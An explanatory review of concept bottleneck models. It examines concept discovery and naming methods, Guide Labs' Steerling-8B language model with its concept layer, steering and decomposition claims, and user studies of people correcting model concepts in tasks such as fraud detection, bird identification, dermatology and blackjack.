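*Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the core ideas but not the full strength of the results. Many active features did not match their names. Missing data may explain some of the difference. According to the notes to the paper's code, only about 68% of the links to the CC3M images still worked, and the team used a tenth of the Places365 files.

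Their remedy is to train the autoencoder further while pulling each feature's direction towards the text vector of its name. After this training, the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.54. People found the resulting concepts more interpretable, but accuracy fell slightly. A stronger pull can bring the similarity close to 1, but the directions would then be little more than text vectors for a list of words, much as in the post-hoc models that take their concepts from text.

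### Relearning the discovered concepts

The method that De Santis and colleagues developed at MIT, reported in March 2026, treats a feature's name as a hypothesis and trains a new unit to match it:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a network that already performs the task, and drop features that are rarely active.
2. Show GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask for a name. Class names aren't allowed.
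3. Have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, half of which activate the feature.
4. Train a new concept layer on these labels, followed by a sparse linear head.

The concepts come from a network that has learned the task, so they should be both detectable and useful. Concepts listed in advance may not be. For example, one such list for skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which an image can't show.

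To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues limit the *number of contributing concepts*. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its logit times its weight. The measure counts how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. With contributions of 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the top two reach 90% and the top three 96%, so the count is 3. At an average of five concepts, accuracy was:

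| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no limit | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| MIT method | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Vision-language-guided, every image checked for every concept | 69.1% | 64.6% | not feasible |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP encoder | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

Discover-then-Name loses the most accuracy under the limit. With the smaller CLIP encoder, its ImageNet accuracy was 46.7% here, compared with the 72.9% Rao and colleagues reported without the limit. It also requires CLIP, while the other methods build on a network trained for the task, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts.

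MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes the limit as five concepts per prediction. In the paper, however, five is an average over images and classes, and the remaining concepts can contribute up to 5% of the total.

The new units predicted their labels well, with an average AUROC of 0.90 on birds, compared with 0.62 for the vision-language-guided model. However, each model was tested on its own concepts, using its own automatic labels. The MIT method also mainly labels images that activate a feature strongly or not at all, which probably makes its test easier.

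Leakage remains a problem. On birds, real concepts did better than random words when the model used three to five per prediction, but at ten or more the two were about equally accurate. Even with few words per prediction, random words did far better than chance. De Santis and colleagues also found that the original vision-language-guided method, which uses class-dependent labels, needed only one or two random words per prediction to nearly match the full network.

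Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts on ImageNet. The names can also be wrong. Some names for skin lesion concepts referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting that showed where a feature was active.

Retraining the units on GPT-4.1's labels helps when a name fits its feature badly, because the new unit learns the named concept instead. But the new unit may then differ from anything the original network used, which weakens the claim that the model's explanations use the network's own concepts. As with other discovery methods, the user cannot choose the concepts.

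## Language models built around a concept layer

Most concept bottleneck models classify images. The design took longer to reach text, partly because it needs concept labels. An early text version, the Text Bottleneck Model, relied on GPT-4 to label the concepts in every text, which limited it to samples of 250 texts. Sun and colleagues removed that step in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). Their models, CB-LLMs, can learn from datasets of over 500,000 texts and can generate text as well as classify it.

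The concepts were still narrow, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. For AGNews, a collection of news articles, the concepts included world, sport, business and technology news. These are also the dataset's own categories, so a unit for one of them is nearly the same as the label to be predicted.

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs wrote the technical report on Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

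### A concept library for general text

A general language model may have to write about anything, so Guide Labs needed a far longer list of concepts and a way to apply it to a trillion tokens. It built both with a pipeline called Atlas:

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code.
2. Have a language model, Mistral Small, write 10 to 15 short tags for each passage, such as "fishing techniques". This produced about 14 million different tags.
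3. Turn each tag into a vector and group the vectors into 80,000 clusters. Drop the roughly 17,000 clusters whose tags don't belong together, have Mistral write a name and description for each of the others, and merge near-duplicates.
4. Train a small classifier on 2.3 million passages, then use it to label the whole training corpus of about 11 billion passages.

The final list has 33,732 concepts. About 126 come from fixed lists of tones, references to demographic groups, and topics related to AI alignment, and the rest come from the clusters.

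Mistral also rated how relevant the labels were to their passages, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them averaged 3.50. The classifier's labels, which Steerling-8B trains on, averaged 2.94, just below 3 ("moderately present"). Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or more as a success, although 2 means only a weak or tangential connection. People rated small samples of the tags and derived concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

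Since Mistral wrote the names as well as rating them, Guide Labs ran a separate study with people. For each concept, the researchers listed the words that are unusually common in its passages, ranked by

lift(*w*, *c*) = *P*(*w* | *c*) / *P*(*w*)

Nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts and wrote names of their own. In 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that they did not. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

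| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name vector | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The automatic names therefore fit at least as well as human ones. However, the comparison covers only 0.1% of the library, and the word lists come from passages the classifier labelled. The comparison also does not test whether Steerling-8B's own units respond to the concepts.

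### An exact sum for every score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to predict tokens that have been masked in some positions of a text. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order, before moving on to the next block. The concept layer doesn't depend on diffusion, and Guide Labs also added it to ordinary models that predict one token at a time.

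The layer sits between the last of the 32 transformer blocks and the output head, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. It receives an activation vector *h* of 4,096 numbers and computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 known concepts, and for each of 101,196 *unknown* concepts that have no labels. Every concept also has a learned vector, *K*ᵢ if it is known and *U*ⱼ if it is not. The layer then splits *h* into three parts:

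*h* = Σ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + ε

The residual ε is whatever the concepts leave out. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one token. The output head scores a token *y* by taking the dot product of *h* with a vector *W*ᵧ, so the score splits in the same way:

score(*y*) = Σ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *W*ᵧ) + Σ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ · *W*ᵧ) + ε · *W*ᵧ

Suppose that *h* is (3, 2) and the vector for the word "judge" is (2, 1), which gives a score of 8. With invented concepts, the sum might look like this:

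| Part | Activation | Concept vector | Share of *h* | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: court proceedings | 0.9 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 4.5 |
| Known: sports officials | 0.1 | (1, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 | (1, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| Residual | | | (0.6, 0.7) | 1.9 |
| Total | | | (3, 2) | 8.0 |

The sum would be exact with any concepts, because the residual is defined as the remainder, so its exactness is not evidence that the concepts are named correctly. For example, if "court proceedings" had the unrelated vector (−1, 1), its contribution would drop to −0.9, the residual's would rise to 7.3, and the total would still be 8.

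Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the model relied mostly on the residual. To discourage this, they apply dropout to the residual during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual, so every score had to come from known and unknown concepts. When Guide Labs compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters, the version without a residual performed worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text where guessing gives 25% accuracy, it levelled off at around 31% instead of 36%.

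By contrast, Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a large model trained with a residual may be able to do without it afterwards, but they leave it unclear how much the residual contributes.

### Training token units from passage labels

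Atlas labels whole passages, while the concept layer has an activation for every token. The training bridges the gap by computing the probability that a concept appears at least once in the passage:

*P* = 1 − Π (1 − *k*ₜ)

Here *k*ₜ is the concept's activation at token *t*. If the activations on three tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.05, then *P* = 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83. The *concept loss* compares *P* with the passage's label.

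One strongly activated token is enough to satisfy this loss, even if that token doesn't express the concept. A unit could activate only at the end of the passage, for example, and still match the label. The loss is strict for absent concepts, since an activation of only 0.01 on each of 150 tokens gives *P* = 0.78. The loss also treats every unlabeled concept as absent, even though the classifier may have missed it.

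Two further losses shape the unknown concepts. The *reconstruction loss* trains them to reproduce what remains of *h* after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts. The *independence loss* discourages them from duplicating the known ones. For a batch of *B* tokens and vectors of length *d*, it is

*L*(independence) = ‖Ψᵀ Φ‖² / (*d*²(*B* − 1))

where the rows of Φ hold the known part of each token's vector, the rows of Ψ hold the unknown part, and both have had their means subtracted. The loss is zero when no coordinate of one part is correlated with any coordinate of the other.

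Like whitening, the loss addresses only linear overlap. Madsen and colleagues argue that attribution requires only linear independence, because every score is a linear sum. This argument is reasonable for dividing up a score but weaker for removing a concept, because a non-linear trace of the concept could survive among the unknown concepts. The loss also compares only the two totals, so it does not prevent known concepts from overlapping with each other.

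The main objective of predicting tokens encourages leakage. To limit it, the training often uses *teacher forcing*, which replaces the predicted activations of the known concepts with their labels before computing the output. The replacement rate falls from 100% to 50% during the main training run. It then falls to zero in a final stage of 150 billion tokens, because no labels are available when the model is in use.

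In a smaller test, letting the rate fall to zero early clearly lowered *known concept alignment*. Guide Labs measures this by finding the tokens whose scores a concept's vector raises most and having Mistral grade, from 1 to 5, how well they match the concept's name. Alignment rose to about 3.7 with the rate held at 50% but leveled off near 2.6 when the rate fell to zero.

### How much the named concepts contribute

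Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B detects known concepts in held-out text with an AUROC of 0.962. The technical report instead gives a concept loss of 0.002. This low figure is hard to interpret because each passage has only about eight labels out of 33,732. If the loss is averaged over concepts, as its size suggests, a model that gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would also score about 0.002.

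Known concept alignment is better evidence of how the model uses its concepts, because the output head is linear and the tokens at the top of a concept's list are therefore the ones it directly promotes. The finished model averages 3.77, between "partially" and "mostly" matching the concept's name, which is decent for a property that the main training run never directly rewarded. However, none of these measures tests exclusivity.

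The most prominent figure in the release is that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. In the later report the share is 87.6%. Its formula is

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to the token's score. In the "judge" example the share is 6.1/8, or 76%, and known concepts supply most of it. It would be the same if they supplied 0.1 and the unknown concepts 6.0. The technical report gives no separate figure for the known concepts, so the share does not reveal how much of the output runs through anything with a name chosen in advance.

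The absolute values also cause a problem when contributions cancel out. If the known concepts add 6 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 6 and the residual adds 2, the concept module's share is 12/14, or 86%, even though its net contribution is zero.

People can name many of the unknown concepts afterwards, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the tokens that a concept promotes suggest its name. Concepts named this way include British spellings, the word "you" in six languages and typing errors. Most unknown concepts scored about 0.20–0.30 on a measure of coherence computed from the model's representations, compared with 0.35–0.45 for known ones. A language model rated the two groups about equally crisp and useful.

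A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, likens the design to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output head. It objects that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This objection is wrong as stated, because each active concept directly enters the score, but the underlying concern is more reasonable, because the units may still carry information beyond their labeled concepts.

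The concept layer doesn't explain the computation that comes before it. The module holds about 4% of the model's parameters, and the 32 transformer blocks that precede it work like those of any other model. For a question about the month six months after August, the layer might show that a calendar concept raised the score of "February", but not how the model did the addition. Madsen and colleagues say that they don't claim the entire model is understandable, and that their guarantee covers specific questions, such as which concepts contributed to a score. Their method for tracing outputs to the prompt estimates which words mattered, but it doesn't describe the steps in between either.

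### Performance and scale

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% over seven benchmarks, about 10% lower in relative terms than the six models' average of 57.8%. The best of the six, OLMo 2, reaches 67.3%.

Steerling-8B scores higher overall than two older models, LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but it would fall slightly behind both without GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After a final training stage with extra mathematics, it scores 44.4% on GSM8K, against 13.1% for LLaMA2 7B and 17.4% for DeepSeek 7B.

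This comparison can't show how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the models also differ in data and in how they generate text. Some of Steerling-8B's problems had causes other than the concept layer. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter during the second half of the main run, which Guide Labs traced to masking too much of the text. The final stage corrected the masking and raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

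A fairer test is to train the same network with and without the layer. Madsen and colleagues did this for ordinary and diffusion models of many sizes, then fitted a power law, *L* ∝ *C*^α, to the lowest loss *L* at each compute budget *C*. The layer changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 in ordinary models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. Loss therefore fell faster with compute when the layer was present, with no sign of a penalty that grows with scale.

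According to the report, the layer's slopes are probably too steep. The concept module makes up 89% of the smallest network, which has about 10 million parameters, so small models look unusually bad and larger ones seem to catch up quickly. The largest of these runs also used about 250 times less compute than Steerling-8B, and the report includes no matching 8-billion-parameter model without concepts. The evidence for a small, fixed penalty is therefore good over the range tested, but any claim beyond that range is an extrapolation.

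The claim that interpretability improves with scale needs more qualification. In the small models, all four of Guide Labs' measures did improve with compute:

| Measure | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Share from the concept module | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Known concept alignment (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.77 |

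But an alignment of 3.77 is barely above the roughly 3.7 that a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached in the teacher-forcing test after training on at most 30 billion tokens. The fitted curve levels off at 3.92. Ismail and colleagues also found that concept detection stayed flat across model sizes, although the separation between pathways improved. On this evidence, larger models are no harder to read by these measures, but it is uncertain how much easier they are.

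### Steering with the concept vectors

Because the sum is exact, a simple way to control the model would be to change a concept's activation and leave the other parts alone. Guide Labs mostly steers by adding the concept's vector to the activations at masked positions, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The later blocks then process the change before it reaches the concept layer, and the sum can't be used to predict how they will alter it.

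To suppress a concept, the method subtracts the vector instead and also lowers the scores of the tokens that the concept promotes. Guide Labs adjusts only these tokens because subtracting the concept's whole contribution would also raise the scores of tokens that the concept normally lowers. For a publishing concept, subtracting the whole contribution removed words like "ISBN" but promoted "problem" and "breakpoint".

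In the main test, Mistral rated generated texts from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed a target concept and for their quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After the main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
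| After the main run, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After the final stage, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. After the main run, steering failed to activate about a third of the concepts at any strength. Madsen and colleagues think this happened because training had not included added vectors. The final stage therefore included short phases that added a concept's vector at tokens labelled with that concept, then rewarded the model for activating the right unit and for favouring words typical of the concept.

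A shorter trial compared the final stage with and without this practice. The concept score rose only from 1.21 to 1.24, while quality rose from 0.99 to 1.14. Even after the full final stage, steering only matched what prompting had achieved on the earlier version, and the report gives no prompting score for the finished model.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen concludes that both remain high, but 0.783 is below 1, the score the technical report's rubric assigns when a concept is only weakly present. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies the same tools to harmful outputs, finding the concepts behind a text and then suppressing them. One demonstration involves instructions for making explosives.

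An outside test went badly for the method. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 medical messages and checked whether its answers recognised the 144 that described a hazard. It caught 51. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between caught and missed hazards of that type, and overwrote those activations in the concept layer. (They describe the library as medical, but it is general.) The results below are for 132 hazards written by a physician:

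| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to hazards | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between the two rows was not statistically significant. Basu and colleagues tried five fixed values for the hazard concepts, and zero worked best, which is odd if those concepts help the model recognise hazards.

Part of this may be noise, because Basu and colleagues report random sampling for the baseline answers and mention deterministic generation only for two of the other methods they tested. Steerling-8B detected 36% of the physician's hazards at baseline. If every answer were a new random draw at that rate, about 36% of the misses would become detections and 64% of the detections would become misses, which is close to the result with random concepts. The model was also a base model not trained to follow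 instructions, and the edits differed from the steering method Guide Labs recommends. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the edits do harm, but it does count against the idea that a user can fix a decision just by overwriting the concepts that seem related to it.

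## Whether aligned units help the people who use them

In nearly all the experiments so far, a computer made the corrections by copying in the true concept labels. A person making corrections has to notice that a concept is wrong, know the right value and decide whether to believe the new answer. Knab and colleagues count such corrections among the main advantages of concept bottleneck models, but researchers have rarely tested them with people. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier user studies and singles out only two that measured how well people performed with concept explanations.

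### Classifying emails and birds with a model's help

Bogani and colleagues ran two studies of their own with 705 people from the UK, whom they recruited online. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people told Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Each person classified ten items without feedback. The model was right about eight of the ten and wrong about two. There were four conditions:

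- **No support:** people saw only the email or photograph.
- **Label only:** they also saw the model's answer.
- **Fixed concepts:** they saw the answer and six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails or "striped chest" for birds, each marked as detected or not.
- **Adjustable concepts:** they could also click on a concept to switch it on or off, which updated the model's answer.

| Condition | Emails correct | Birds correct | Birds correct when the model was right |
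|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

For emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, but the concepts did not significantly improve it beyond the label alone. For birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than unaided people, and the label-only group did not. However, neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group. The model alone would have scored 80% on these items, only three points below the best groups.

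The two studies disagree on whether concepts also help people catch the model's mistakes. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. In the bird study, the averages imply that unaided people were right on roughly 70% of the photographs the model got wrong, compared with about half for people who saw fixed concepts. That difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.058), but it suggests that a plausible list of features can make a wrong answer more convincing.

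About a third of the people with adjustable concepts never clicked on one. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above label-only support (*p* = 0.049). This is the main evidence that changing concepts helps, and it is fairly weak, because the exclusion removes the least engaged people from this group but not from the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement for emails. But in their tables, the odds ratio for a correct answer, relative to label-only support, rose from 1.15 to 1.41 for emails and from 1.39 to 1.89 for birds. Engagement could therefore explain much of the gain.

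Corrections look more helpful when the items on which people changed a concept are compared with the rest. People were right about 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the controls. But the sparrow task was both less familiar than the email task and based on clearer concepts, so the studies can't separate the effects of the first two conditions. Another possible explanation is that correcting the concepts could improve the sparrow model much more than the email model. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true labels raised the email model's accuracy on its test set only from 92.3% to 93%, while the sparrow model's accuracy rose from 81.4%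 to 100%.

Bogani and colleagues also excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those who failed were in the group without support. The people who remained in that group were probably unusually attentive, so the study may understate how much the model helped.

Adjustable concepts made people somewhat more confident about birds, with a median of 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3 for unaided people. The three groups that had the model's help did not differ in their overall trust in it. In both studies, though, people who had changed concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the model could outperform a novice.

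Seeing the model's concept errors may explain this. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people who could not adjust the concepts tended to reject more of the model's correct answers as the number of wrong concepts grew, while those who could adjust them did not. The two trends differed significantly (*p* = 0.042), but neither was clearly different from zero on its own.

### How good people's corrections are

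People in the bird study changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Although people changed wrong values at a higher rate, most of their changes could still be to right values, because right values usually far outnumber wrong ones. The email model's precision and recall imply that it got about 10% of concept values wrong on its full test set. At that rate, about four in five changes would overwrite a value that matched the label. The emails in the study included more of the model's mistakes, but most changes would still be to right values unless over 29% of the values were wrong.

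Not all of these changes were errors. Some people probably clicked just to see what would happen, and the labels are debatable. Two of the researchers independently marked the concepts in the study's emails and agreed on only 74% of them, compared with 90% for the bird photographs.

Missed errors matter at least as much. Even for birds, people left two thirds of the wrong values unchanged. The sparrow model reaches 100% because a simulated user corrects every wrong value, while people with the same controls were right 83% of the time. CUB's species-wide labels also inflate the simulated accuracy, because they always differ between these two species.

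### Dermatologists and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant medical evidence. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma, a skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A bottleneck model with 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", provided a second opinion. The model diagnosed 70% of these photographs correctly. All participants could adjust the concepts with sliders, and half also saw saliency maps.

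Seven of the twelve doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. These seven doctors' own diagnoses were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who changed nothing. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a very large effect. It also had no group without the model, so it can't show whether the model helped the doctors. Unlike in a clinic, the doctors had no patient histories and only one photograph of each case.

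The doctors' changes generally made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the model weighs concepts differently from doctors. That is plausible, but they classed about half of the changes as exploratory because the doctor tried several values or chose one in the middle of the scale.

When the doctors left the concept sliders alone, they agreed with the model on 82% of photographs. The model was right on only 70% of all the photographs, so Furby and colleagues suspect that the doctors trusted it too much. But the doctors may have left the sliders alone on the photographs where the model was right.

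In a larger study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. One version of the model chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The other did so 81.3% of the time, because Furby and colleagues had trained it on cards with a different design for aces and sevens.

Showing the concepts raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one (*p* = 0.042 for the two combined). Changing the concepts brought no significant further gain. Among people who had sliders but no saliency maps, the results depended on the model:

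| Model | Good moves, changed concepts | Good moves, changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| Less accurate | 84.3% | 75.7% |

The pattern makes sense, since a model that is nearly always right leaves little to correct. With the better model, players' changes made the concepts less precise, at least partly because the players were experimenting. But each of the study's eight groups had only 13 people, and those who used the sliders had chosen to do so.

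Corrections have worked better where the user is the authority. People know their own interests, whereas a doctor correcting "scale" on a photograph can be mistaken. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender whose accuracy rose by 20–47% when people edited the concepts in their own profiles.

### Unsure users and when to ask them

People are often unsure about a concept, for example when a bird's tail is hidden. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) used chest X-rays and a task of adding handwritten digits to simulate users who entered a probability instead of a definite yes or no. Even low uncertainty significantly reduced the benefit of corrections, both in standard bottleneck models and in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector.

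Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, even when the users' uncertainty differed from that in training. Too much uncertainty in training did harm. Real answers are also harder to use, because the people who labelled the CUB bird photographs marked their confidence as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues note that someone has to convert these words into numbers, and that the choice of numbers affects the model's accuracy.

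A model can also learn when a person's answer is worth having. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give every concept, and the final answer, an extra option of asking a person. Each mistake costs 1, whoever makes it, and each question costs λ. The best policy is therefore to ask whenever

λ + *P*(person wrong) < *P*(model wrong)

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a crest. It should defer to someone who is wrong 10% of the time, because 0.1 + 0.1 is less than 0.3, but not to someone who is wrong 25% of the time, because 0.25 + 0.1 is more than 0.3. Training approximates this rule from examples of the person's answers.

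The benefit depends on what the person knows. One test used everyday images whose concepts could not distinguish some of the classes, such as deer and cats. Accuracy reached 98.4% when asking questions carried no penalty, and the model still gave 82% of the final answers. When the penalty was high, accuracy fell to about 83%, the level of an ordinary bottleneck model.

For birds, Pugnana and colleagues simulated a person who always knew the species but made mistakes about its attributes, at rates based on the annotators' stated confidence. Asking this person about attributes was no better than asking only about the species. In one case, though, the model selected five of a sparrow's 112 attributes to be checked, and the answers corrected its prediction of the species.

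All of these answers came from existing labels or simulations, so the results show that a model can learn whom to rely on, but they don't show that people work well with it. The method also applies the same penalty to every question, although checking a bird's throat is usually easier than naming its species.

### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Corrections would be especially useful on inputs unlike the training data, where a model makes more mistakes. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested models on images with random black and white specks and found that some designs respond worst to corrections on such inputs.

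When a user corrects every concept in a standard bottleneck model, the head receives the same numbers for a noisy image as for a clean one, so accuracy is the same. In a concept embedding model, the vector that a correction selects still depends on the image. Noise can push that vector outside the range the head was trained on, and the correction does not bring it back. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*, and it also affects models with side channels for the same reason.

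Their own design, MixCEM, divides each concept's vector into a part *g* that is the same for every image and a part *r*(*x*) that depends on the image:

*c* = *g* + (1 − *H*(*p*)) *r*(*x*)

Here *H*(*p*) is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability. At *p* = 0.5 the entropy is 1, which removes the second part, while at *p* = 0.99 about 92% of it remains. This works because noisy images usually make the predictions less certain. Training also includes a loss on predictions made from only the fixed parts and the true concepts, so the head can work without *r*(*x*).

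Noise still lowers MixCEM's accuracy. With a quarter of the bird attributes and specks on 5% of the pixels, its accuracy without corrections fell from 74.5% to 29.7%, while that of concept embeddings fell from 74.4% to 24.1%. Its advantage was larger with corrections, which improved accuracy by up to about 48% over concept embeddings on noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts. Even then, MixCEM did not always recover its accuracy on clean images.

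Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues have in mind cases like a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still read. But they tested MixCEM on photographs of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects, and again used true labels as the corrections. They acknowledge that the method may fail if the noise that confuses the encoder also hides the concept from a person, who then can't correct it. It could also fail when the encoder is confidently wrong, because low entropy leaves most of the image-dependent part in place.
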